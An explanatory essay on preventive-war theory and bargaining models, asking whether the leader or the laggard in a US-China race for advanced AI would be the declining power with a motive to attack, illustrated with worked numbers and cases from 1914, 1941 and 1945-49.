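# Capability levels and trajectories: which side in an AI race is the declining power?

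## What do "declining power" and "preventive attack" mean?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to a rival if it waits. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens, and historians have given similar explanations for the outbreak of war in 1914 and for Pearl Harbor. In the last few years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea to ask whether a race between the United States and China to build far more capable AI could end with one of them attacking the other. The answer depends partly on which of the two is the declining power, which is not necessarily the one that is behind.

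Suppose country A would have a 70% chance of winning a war against country B today, but B is growing faster, and both governments expect A's chance to fall to 50% in five years. A is the stronger side, but it is losing ground. A would also be losing ground if it were the weaker side, with a 30% chance today and an expected 10% in five years. In both cases A's chance falls by twenty points, which gives A a reason to prefer fighting soon to fighting later if there is to be a war. Whether a 30% chance is worth taking is a separate question.

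An actor's level is how much power it has at a given moment, and its trajectory is the likely path of its power relative to its rival's from then on. The declining side is the side that expects its relative power to fall, whatever its current level, and its rival is the rising side. A state that has already fallen a long way but expects to fall no further is weak but not declining in this sense. The percentages are win probabilities, the chance that a given side would win a war fought at a given time, which formal models of war use to measure relative power.

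### The preventive motive

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy argued that the motive for preventive war arises when political leaders perceive that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and fear the consequences.

In this definition, decline is relative, so a state can improve every year and still be the declining side. Suppose one country's forces are twice the size of its rival's and grow by 3% a year, while the rival's grow by 8%. After fifteen years the first country's forces have grown by more than half, but the rival's have just overtaken them. The word "potential" extends the definition to whatever future armies will come from, and Levy remarks that the true sources of a military threat are often economic. The decline is also a matter of perception. The historian Fritz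 Fischer wanted to speak of preventive war only where the target really did intend to attack within a few years. Levy rejects this because the concept is about the motive of the side that strikes, which depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders who misread the trend can have that motive just as strongly.

In a later essay, *Preventive War* (2011), Levy names three things a declining state fears: less bargaining leverage, growing demands from an increasingly powerful adversary, and the risk of having to fight later in worse circumstances. He sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". The particular quarrel between the two states is secondary. A limited shift in power can be enough, even if the rival never overtakes the declining state, when it carries the rival across an important threshold. The clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981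 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to deny them that one capability, with little fear that either country would soon surpass it overall.

The strength of the motive, on Levy's 1987 account, depends on what a state's leaders expect about four things:

1. how fast their military power will decline;
2. how far inferior they will be in the end;
3. how probable a later war is;
4. how probable it is that they would win a war now, at an acceptable cost.

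The speed of decline matters partly because leaders seldom know how far a rival will rise, and Levy suggests that they take the speed of the rise as a sign of its eventual extent. A fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. It also matters whether leaders expect the decline to last. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy regards as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

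The first two items on the list concern trajectory. The fourth depends on level, because a side that is weak today will usually have a poor chance of winning today. Levy therefore concludes that weaker states rarely act on the preventive motive, though any state in decline relative to a particular adversary can do so, and he offers Japan in 1941 as a possible case. A state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing opponent also has little reason to hurry, because it faces no immediate threat to its position.

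### A motive is not yet a decision

States often do not attack a rising rival. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and then China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy gives both as examples of decline without preventive war. He treats the preventive motive as one cause of war among several and knows of no case in which it was sufficient by itself. A theory of preventive war can therefore identify which side has a reason to attack without predicting that it will.

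Part of the explanation is that a declining state has alternatives to war. It can look for allies, build up its armaments or revive its economy. The motive for war weakens if one of these looks promising and strengthens if they fail. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt received Czech arms in 1955. Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war was coming anyway and, in Levy's reading, had failed to get arms of their own from France or the United States.

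Preventive war is also a gamble. Bismarck compared it to "suicide for fear of death". A leader who fights now faces the political consequences of the war, while a leader who waits can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor, which should make elected politicians especially reluctant to fight. But psychologists have found that people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a government in decline expects losses whatever it does. Levy therefore thinks preventive war may be more tempting than the argument about politicians suggests. It is hard to say how a given leader will weigh these things, even with the archives open.

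### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack aims to forestall an expected loss of relative power, even if no enemy attack is in sight. It differs from a preemptive attack, which responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent and aims to gain the advantage of moving first. Newspapers and governments use the two terms more or less interchangeably. In Levy's classification, Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields was preemptive and its strike on the Iraqi reactor was preventive. Either kind of attack can range from a single air raid to all-out war.

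A government that preempts would often rather avoid war but feels it has no choice, while a government acting preventively wants the war, or at least wants it now rather than later. Even so, it may not want to fire the first shot. German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise, yet they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed. Knowing who opened fire is therefore not enough to identify the side with the preventive motive.

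Preventive and preemptive motives can be hard to separate in practice. The less time a declining state has left for other remedies, the more its position resembles that of a state expecting an attack, and Levy considers a situation with both motives present particularly destabilising. The distinction also matters legally, because preemptive war may be lawful and preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI do not always observe it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, but the war it describes would be preventive because the motive is fear of a future shift in power.

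### Why the two sides do not simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so it is puzzling that reasonable governments ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) complained that most explanations don't address this puzzle. An explanation has to show why the two sides could not reach a settlement that both would have preferred, not just that a state could gain by fighting.

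In the first example, suppose that A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each, and that a war would cost each side 10. If A has a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 70 minus 10, or 60, from a war. B can expect 30 minus 10, or 20. Any peaceful division that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than fighting. The costs of war create this room for agreement, even when one side is much stronger than the other.

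Fearon finds two main reasons governments can still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, as in preventive war, where a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger.

In five years A will win only half the time, so by the same calculation it can expect only 40 from a war. B will then be able to push A down to about 40, and both governments can see this coming. B does not want to be attacked while it is still the weaker side, so it would gladly promise today to leave A with 60 for good. But no court or police force can hold B to that promise, and in five years B will have good reason to ask for more. Until the balance shifts, B could offer A more than 60, even the whole province. But if A's expected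 decline is large enough compared with the losses from war, even that would not make up for the poor terms that follow, and A does better to attack.

This argument does not require either side to be confused or malicious. A and B agree about who is stronger and by how much, and each understands what the other wants. A attacks, as Fearon says, "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears that B will attack it later. This differs in emphasis from Levy's third factor, the probability of a later war, because in Fearon's version decline would hurt A even if everyone were certain that no later war would come.

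Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a pro-Slav policy in the Balkans, which could destabilize Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might in principle have promised to push less hard. But once it was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its broader intentions. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, so the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it on its own.

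If the sources of strength can be transferred, the rising side may do well to give some up, or to limit its own growth, to avoid being attacked. European states that gained territory in the balance-of-power era did something similar when they allowed others "compensation". Robert Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive war and preemptive attack.

### Why the question arises for AI

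Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A decisive strategic advantage is a position so strong that no rival could stop its holder from achieving its aims.

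Suppose one country could get such an advantage by reaching superintelligence first. Its rival would face a rapid decline with no obvious limit, and an extreme form of the commitment problem, because nobody could make the winner keep its earlier promises. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that penalties that look heavy today might look trivial to a country that powerful, and that its intentions might change along with its power. They also note that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, as better systems help to build the next ones. If so, today's gap between the two countries is a poor guide to the gap in a few years.

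It is far from certain that AI can do this. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon himself argues that AGI would not let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which would limit how far the loser could decline. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, though they add that either might risk it if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. But the preventive motive depends on what leaders expect, and Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that decision-makers' beliefs about AI progress matter more for stability than its true rate. He also counts actions short of war as preventive attacks, including cyberattacks, sabotage of data centres and the assassination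 of researchers. A government might order some of these on a much weaker motive than it would need for a war.

Either side in an AI race could have the motive for a preventive attack, because either could expect to decline. The leader is the actor with more advanced AI today, and the laggard is the one with less advanced AI, whatever their trajectories. A laggard is declining if it expects the leader to pull away, and a leader that alone has AGI is declining if it expects others to catch up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war relatively more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, though they rate its probability as low in absolute terms. A laggard may also be rising. Mueller describes a China content to let American firms reach AGI first, because it expects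 to copy their work and put it to better use. Such a China would be behind but would not expect to decline, and attacking the American laboratories would cut off the research it hoped to copy.

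## Why would a side that is already weaker attack because it expects to decline?

If a country is about to become much weaker, its rival will soon be able to dictate terms, and even a 30% chance of winning a war now may be worth more than living under those terms. The bargaining model that Fearon published in 1995, and that Powell extended in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows how far a side must expect to fall before attacking is better than keeping the peace. It also implies that below a certain level of strength, no decline, however steep, gives a side a reason to attack.

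### The model

Two sides share a prize worth 1 per period, such as the yearly income from a disputed province. The rivalry has no fixed end. In each period the rising side proposes a division, and the declining side either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on.

Four numbers describe the declining side's position:

- p₁ is its win probability if it fights now.
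- p₂ is its win probability if it fights in any later period, and is lower than p₁.
- c is what a war costs it in every period from the outbreak onwards, as a share of the prize.
- d, the discount factor, is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later.

With d = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period, 0.81 if it comes the period after, and so on. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10 today.

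If the declining side fights now, it can expect p₁ − c in every period, so:

War now = (p₁ − c) / (1 − d)

To find out whether any peace could be better, suppose that the rising side is as generous as it can be. Today it can hand over the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on it is stronger, and it has no reason to offer more than the least its rival will accept instead of fighting, which is p₂ − c. So:

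Best peace = 1 + d(p₂ − c) / (1 − d)

This holds as long as p₂ is at least c. If p₂ is lower, a later war would cost the declining side more than it could expect to win, so the rising side does not need to offer it anything and the second term is zero.

The declining side does better to attack when war now is worth more than the best peace. Rearranging the two formulas gives:

p₁ − p₂ > ((1 − d) / d) × (1 + c − p₁)

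The term on the left is the expected fall in win probability. On the right, 1 + c − p₁ is what the declining side sacrifices today by attacking, because it gives up a whole prize for a war worth p₁ − c in that period. In return, it avoids a loss of p₁ − p₂ in every later period. With d = 0.9, all the later periods together are worth nine times as much as today, so attacking is worthwhile if the fall is more than a ninth of the sacrifice.

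Fearon's own formula is equivalent but looks different because he writes it with the rising side's chances and counts the cost of war once, at the outbreak. With d = 0.9, a cost of 0.05 in every period amounts to a single cost of 0.5, or half of one period's prize.

### A laggard and a leader

Suppose d = 0.9, c = 0.05, and a laggard's probability of winning a war is about to fall from 0.30 to 0.05. War now is worth 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 to the laggard. The best possible peace is worth only 1, because the laggard would get the whole prize today and nothing afterwards. The laggard therefore does better to attack, even though it has a 70% chance of losing.

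For a leader with a 0.80 chance of winning, war now is worth 7.5. If that chance is about to fall to 0.78, the best peace is worth 7.57, so the leader does better to accept it. If the chance is about to fall to 0.70, the best peace is worth 6.85, so the leader does better to attack.

| Win probability now | Win probability later | War now | Best peace | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
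| 0.80 | 0.78 | 7.50 | 7.57 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.50 | 6.85 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.80 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 | No |

The declining side compares its present chances of winning with its future chances, regardless of which side is ahead. The condition for attacking is the same whether its win probability is above or below 0.5, the point that separates the weaker side from the stronger.

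Powell's terms can wrongly suggest that only the stronger of two states starts a preventive war. He calls the declining side "temporarily strong" and the rising side "temporarily weak", and writes that "the strong state will attack before the distribution of power shifts against it". By "strong" he means strong compared with the state's own future. So the laggard in the example is temporarily strong with a 30% chance of winning, and its rival is temporarily weak with a 70% chance.

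### How weak is too weak?

A side's level still matters, because p₁ also appears on the right of the condition. The weaker a side is, the larger the decline it must expect before it has a reason to attack. With the same d and c, a side at 0.80 has a reason to attack if it expects to lose more than 2.8 percentage points, while a side at 0.30 must expect to lose more than 8.3. The thresholds differ because the bribe adds more for a weaker side. A leader at 0.80 can expect 0.75 from a war in the current period, so an offer of the whole prize adds only 0.25. The laggard can expect 0.25, so the same offer adds 0.75.

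When both sides expect equal falls, both therefore have a reason to attack, but the stronger side has more to gain. Attacking is worth 1.45 more than the best peace for a side that expects to fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and 1.05 more for a side that expects to fall from 0.30 to 0.10.

Expected decline gives a side a reason to attack only if its current chance of winning, p₁, is high enough. Suppose the side expects peace to bring it nothing after today. The rising side can still give it the whole prize today, which is worth 1. War is worth more than that only if (p₁ − c)/(1 − d) > 1, which means p₁ > 1 − d + c. With the numbers used here, that threshold is 0.15, so a side with a 12% chance of winning has no preventive reason to attack, however far it is going to fall.

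The floor depends on how much the rising side can transfer. Few governments could give a rival everything in dispute, even for a year. If the rising side can transfer at most half of the prize, the floor drops to 0.10, and if it can transfer nothing, the floor is c. A floor of 0.15 is therefore high for actual disputes, unless the costs of war are also higher.

The cost of war, c, may well be higher than 0.05 per period, which is low for a war. The minimum win probability at which the laggard has a reason to attack rises point for point with c. At a cost of 0.25 it is 0.35, so the laggard with a 30% chance of winning no longer has a reason to attack. For a war between nuclear powers, c could be higher than any possible win probability, in which case neither side in the model has a reason to start one. A side could still have a reason to choose a less costly form of attack, such as sabotage,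 if that would also stop the shift in power.

### Patience makes war more likely

The discount factor has an even larger effect, because a weak side attacks only if it cares a good deal about the future. With d = 0.5, the laggard that is about to fall from 0.30 to 0.05 values war now at 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, while the best peace is still worth 1. The rising side can therefore offer it enough today to prevent a war, even though both sides foresee the decline. The floor in this case is 0.55, so no side that expects to lose a war would start one.

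This runs against a familiar idea about cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties tempted to cheat each other, people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. When power is shifting, expecting to meet again gives the declining side more reason to attack, because its coming weakness matters more. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, reach the same conclusion from a different model, for disputes in which open conflict would change the adversaries' future positions.

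Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's version in a laboratory with 72 students playing in pairs. One player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and the other could accept or force a lottery for all of it. The lottery cost each player 0.2. The responder's chance of winning it was 70% in the first round and 30% in every later round. Tingley set the chance of another round at 30% for half of the students and at 70% for the rest. In theory, responders with a 70% chance of another round should reject every first-round offer, while those with a 30% chance should accept any first-round offer of at least 0.73.

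Once the players had some experience, responders rejected 63% of first-round offers in the 70% group and 51% in the 30% group. When Tingley counted only offers of at least half the resource, the difference was clearer, at 61% and 45%. The effect went in the predicted direction but was much smaller than the theory implies, and responders often fought where the theory predicts no fighting. Part of the reason is that proposers in the 30% group made low offers, averaging 0.63. The experiment supports the claim about patience, but it did not test whether people attack when they are already behind, because the responder began as the stronger player and ended as the weaker one.

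### Why the rising side waits

The same arithmetic gives a rising side good reason to avoid a fight and make concessions while it is still vulnerable. The laggard's rival has a 70% chance of winning now and will soon have a 95% chance. If it fights now, it can expect 6.5. If it gives the laggard the entire prize today and keeps everything from then on, it gets 9. Even if it were determined to fight, it would do better to wait one period, because a war then would be worth 8.1 today.

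Fearon allows for an exception when one side knows something the other does not. A rising state may start a war to show that it is already stronger than others realise. A state that others believe is declining may do the same to show that it is not. Neither would need a war to show its strength if everyone knew the true balance of power, as everyone does in the model.

Promises run into the commitment problem because the rising side would have a strong incentive to break them. If the laggard kept a 0.30 share forever, both sides would do better than they can expect from war, with the laggard getting 3 instead of 2.5 and its rival 7 instead of 6.5. But after the shift, the laggard would have only a 5% chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth nothing to it. The rising side could then break its promise and take the whole prize, getting 10 instead of 7.

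A penalty for breaking the promise would help only if the rising side lost more than 3 by it, the value of the full prize for three periods. Patell and Guest face this difficulty when they look for ways the United States could promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of other countries. One method in the literature on signalling is for a government to tie its hands, for example with a public pledge that it would be embarrassed to break. They doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. And unless the penalty is larger than the gain, a government with aggressive plans can make the same pledge, wait until it is strong and then break it. They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the country to carry out the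 threat. In the model, such a step would stop p₂ from falling so far.

Fearon points out that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining side would have no reason to attack today. But this threat is not believable either, because by then fighting will be worth no more to the declining side than the poor terms on offer.

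### A bad peace, not a later war

In the model, war never occurs after power has shifted, so the declining side has only a bad peace to fear. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. On his reading, Washington worried that conquering Saudi Arabia after Kuwait would give Iraq leverage over the United States, which relied on imported oil. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even after such a conquest.

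The fear of a bad peace often goes together with the fear of a later war, which Levy stresses, but the two call for different remedies. A credible promise by the rising side never to attack would remove the fear of a later war. It would do much less to ease the fear of a bad peace, because a much stronger country can get most of what it wants without fighting.

### What the model assumes

Fearon lets the rising side make all the offers, so it captures everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell lets the declining side make them, so after the shift it keeps p₂ + c in each period rather than p₂ − c, which makes peace more attractive. With the same numbers as before, the laggard falling from 0.30 to 0.05 values the best peace at 1.9 and still attacks. The leader slipping from 0.80 to 0.70 values it at 7.75 and no longer attacks. The floor rises from 0.15 to 0.195. Real bargaining probably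 lies between the two versions, so small declines are a less reliable cause of war than Fearon's formula suggests.

The difference is greatest when both sides are very patient. In Fearon's version, almost any permanent fall is then enough to cause a war. In Powell's, if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, the fall has to be more than eleven percentage points, however patient they are.

Both calculations also assume that the power shift happens all at once. If the laggard instead fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in five equal steps, one per period, the rising side could keep the peace throughout by offering the laggard 0.70 of the prize in the first period, then 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. After that, it could take everything. This is why Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. But under Fearon's rules, a leader at 0.80 that is losing 0.03 per period already has a reason to attack,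 and *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that slow shifts can cause war if they go on for long enough.

If a sudden fall is still some way off, the declining side delays its attack. If the laggard knows that its chance of winning will stay at 0.30 for five periods and then collapse, it can accept modest concessions for four periods and attack in the fifth, while its chance is still 0.30. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that the laggard has accepted its decline.

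Nobody knows in advance how far power will shift. Suppose the laggard thinks its probability of winning might fall from 0.30 to 0.05, but otherwise expects it to stay at 0.30. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of the fall is greater than one in three. Patell and Guest similarly note that other countries may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage from AI is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A government with such doubts needs much less reassurance than one that is certain of the worst, and a modest increase in its confidence might keep it from attacking. The model takes the win probabilities as given, and estimating them from a country's AI capability is a separate and harder problem.

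The shift in power in the model also comes from outside the bargaining, for example from faster economic growth, but sometimes a concession itself causes the shift. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Fearon thinks a main reason was fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. Finland was far weaker than its neighbour, and it risked a war rather than become weaker still. A declining side may turn down a generous-looking offer if it fears that accepting would weaken it further.

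Finally, each side in the model is a single actor with a single prize at stake. A real government may have other rivals, and its leaders may have their own interests. Powell sketches a case in which the faction in power chooses war because victory would make it more likely to stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

He also points out that most models of this kind include a cost for fighting but none for arming. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about what it would take to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower seems to have believed the United States could do it, but worried that the expense "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A state in that position could have a reason to attack even if it did not expect its chance of winning to fall.

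## Do past wars begin with the weaker side or the declining side?

Most of the great-power wars between 1860 and 1945 were started by a state that was declining relative to at least one important rival. Few of the attackers were far weaker than their targets, although Japan in 1941 was, at least economically. But most great powers that decline attack nobody, so decline is more useful for predicting which state will start a war than for predicting whether a war will happen.

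### Two theories of who attacks

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958 and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, a dominant country arranges international affairs to suit itself, and war becomes likely when a dissatisfied rising country has nearly caught up. The rising country is the likely attacker, and it usually attacks while it is still the weaker side.

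Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to start a major war is one that is militarily dominant but declining. He reasoned that a rising state gains by waiting and a weak state can't expect to win. By a major war he means one in which all the great powers fight at the highest intensity and some may be destroyed.

In Organski's theory, the attacker is weaker and rising, while in Copeland's it is stronger and declining. When a strong, declining state starts a war, its strength, its decline, or both might explain the attack. To separate the two explanations, we need cases with other combinations of strength and trajectory, especially states that were weaker than their rivals and still declining.

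Copeland allows for a weaker attacker, but only if it is slightly weaker and there are only two great powers. According to Wei Zongyou's (2002) review, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* (roughly, "another realist reading of the origins of major war"), Copeland holds that when there are several great powers, a declining state attacks only if it has marked military superiority, because the others may combine against it. When there are only two, no third power matters much, so a declining state may attack even if it is merely equal to its rival or slightly weaker.

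Whether a declining state chooses war also depends on the kind of decline. Copeland regards decline as deep if a state's economy, technology and society are stagnating compared with a rival's. Decline is also deep if the state has a strong army but a smaller economy and less potential (population, raw materials, land and education) than its rival. Such a state may well choose war. A state that has only fallen behind in an arms race or lost an ally will usually take a harder line or provoke a crisis, but stop short of war.

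### Germany in 1914

Germany was strong in 1914, but its leaders expected it to weaken. It made more than three times as much steel as Russia, and Copeland argues that its leaders had considered their army superior since 1904. But Russia had more than twice as many people and was industrialising quickly. Russia also planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% and finish modernising its railways by 1917.

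As Levy points out, German generals were confident of winning a war against Russia alone for years to come. But the balance of power was turning against Germany and in favor of the alliance between Russia and France, and the generals feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war.

Some German leaders argued before 1914 that Germany should fight soon, before its position worsened. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Jagow's account is weaker evidence than the 1912 remark because he wrote it after the war, when he had a strong motive to spread the blame.

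Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains. Copeland thinks it was the root cause of the war, and that German leaders used the assassination at Sarajevo to start a war they had been preparing for years. He rejects Fritz Fischer's view that they were trying to escape a crisis at home. Lebow (2010), in *The Past and Future of War*, classes 1914 as an accident, in which an attack on a weak third party drew in one great power after another. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a government can hope for a small war in the Balkans and still accept the risk of a large one if it expects to be in a weaker position in 1917.

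Even Germany's level of power depends on the measure. Lebow and a colleague multiplied each country's economic output by its population. By that measure, Russia was the strongest power in Europe throughout the nineteenth century, and Germany had been the weaker side all along. But people at the time usually named Britain, and later Britain and Germany, as the leading powers.

Russia's conduct is harder to fit into the theory. If Russia was the rising side, the bargaining model implies that it should have made concessions and waited, but it confronted Germany. Levy treats the reason as an open question. He suggests that one side may have misread the trend, that the two sides may have judged it by different parts of military power, or that domestic politics may have outweighed strategy. Historians have studied the states that attack preventively much more closely than the states they attack.

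### Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan was weaker than the United States and falling further behind. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's. The navies were closer in strength, and Japanese planners put their fleet at roughly 70% of American strength in late 1941. They expected the ratio to fall to about 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944, as American shipyards delivered the ships that Congress had already paid for.

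Losing its main supply of oil made Japan's situation more urgent. The United States, which had sold Japan most of its oil, cut off the supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The navy had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less if it had to fight.

Japanese leaders did not think they were the stronger side. In July the emperor asked Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, whether Japan could win as great a victory as it had against the Russian fleet in 1905. Nagano answered that he was not sure of winning at all, but he still favoured fighting before the oil ran out. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told an imperial conference that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited.

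Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the clearest case of a much weaker side attacking because it expected to become weaker still. Levy calls it an important exception to the pattern that weaker states rarely choose preventive war. It also doesn't fit Copeland's rule, since there were several great powers in 1941 and Japan had no marked superiority over the United States. Copeland still reads the attack as preventive. In an essay published alongside Levy's, he traces it to the trade restrictions of the Depression years, which led Japanese leaders to expect to lose access to raw materials.

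Surprise helps explain why a weaker state might think the gamble worth taking. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, argues that a state's chance of winning depends on its military strategy as well as its resources. A strategy of attrition wears the enemy down in a series of battles and favours the side with more men and factories. A strategy of manoeuvre strikes where the enemy is unprepared and can win quickly against a richer opponent. But it becomes less effective as the enemy grows, because a stronger enemy can guard the places it had left exposed. A weaker side with a good plan may therefore have more to lose by waiting than its steel output or ship numbers suggest. Japan also hoped only to seize South-East Asia and then negotiate from behind a defensive line, a much lower standard for winning than conquering the United States.

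Historians disagree about how far Japan's decline was forced on it. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and doing so might have restored Japan's oil supply. Historians who stress this see Japan's refusal to give up its conquests as the main cause of the war. The war can still be read as preventive, but only if Japanese leaders believed that withdrawal would weaken Japan or lead to further demands.

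### The United States from 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. American leaders expected to lose this monopoly but did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. The case is somewhat difficult for Organski's theory because the Soviet Union, the weaker, rising and dissatisfied power, did not attack either. It is also somewhat difficult for Copeland's theory because the United States was the stronger, declining power in a world with only two great powers, where Copeland thinks a declining state needs the least military advantage to attack.

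The American position was weaker than the word "monopoly" implies. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe nor by itself bring about surrender. By these estimates, a war would have been long, with very heavy losses. A state can have a large lead in the most important weapon and still lack a good chance of winning with losses it would accept.

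American officials also misjudged how fast their country was declining. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. In theory, a state that expects a sudden loss of power can wait until shortly before the loss to attack, but only if it knows the date. There is little sign, though, that President Truman was waiting for such a moment.

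Copeland's distinction between kinds of decline offers a partial explanation. Losing its nuclear monopoly was hardly a deep decline for the United States in his sense, because it still had by far the larger economy. He would then expect it to take a hard line towards the Soviet Union rather than start a war, which fits the early Cold War fairly well.

Others look to the American political system. Schweller (1992) argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that authoritarian leaders of declining states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Truman made a similar claim in a September 1950 broadcast, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators. Levy finds Schweller's claim too strong, though he thinks it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight such wars. The American case cannot settle the matter, because the United States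 was a democracy, had few bombs, and was the richer side, and any one of these might have been enough to keep the peace.

### What the counts show

Lee tried not to select cases on the basis that they had ended in war, a fault he finds in Copeland's work and in much other research. He looked for pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 where one side's output changed by at least 20% relative to the other's over roughly a decade, and where the declining side's planners saw the other as their main enemy in some region. Of the twelve cases he found, the declining side started a war in six, the rising side started one in four, and two passed without war.

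Lee also recorded whether the declining side had marked military superiority, which makes it possible to look at level and trajectory together:

| Declining side had marked military superiority | Declining side attacked | Rising side attacked | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Declining states attacked in three of the four cases in which they were clearly superior, and in three of the eight in which they were not. A state's capability level therefore seems to matter, as the attack condition implies. But half of these attacks came from states that were not clearly superior (Japan in 1904 and 1941, and Austria-Hungary in 1914).

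Organski's theory did worst in Lee's test. The rising side had caught up with or overtaken its rival in six cases, but started a war in only two of them. There was a war in all six of the other cases, where the theory implies peace.

All four attacks by rising states are German attacks on Britain and France, in 1914 and 1939. Lee also counts Germany as declining relative to Russia in both periods, so its place in the table depends on which rival it is compared with. If German leaders were thinking mainly of Russia, as Copeland argues for both world wars, every war in the sample began with a state that was losing ground to a rival. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a country with several rivals will usually be losing ground to one of them.

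Twelve also overstates the number of separate cases. The war of 1914 appears four times and the war of 1939 twice, so the ten cases of war come from only six outbreaks. And it is not always clear who started a war. Lee counts France as the attacker in 1870 because France declared war, while Lebow says Prussia provoked the war to unify Germany. Lebow treats Japan in 1904 as a rising power that Russia had foolishly provoked, while Lee treats it as declining. Levy agrees with Lee, because Japan feared the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. Japan was gaining on the great powers in general but expected to lose ground to Russia in East Asia.

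Larger data sets avoid the problem of having few cases but make expectations harder to measure. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to estimate how powerful each state could expect to become, then tested whether this affected the outbreak of war. They found that a state is more likely to be the target of a war if its expected chance of winning future wars goes up. This is good evidence for the part of the theory about trajectory, including its prediction that the other state attacks the rising one.

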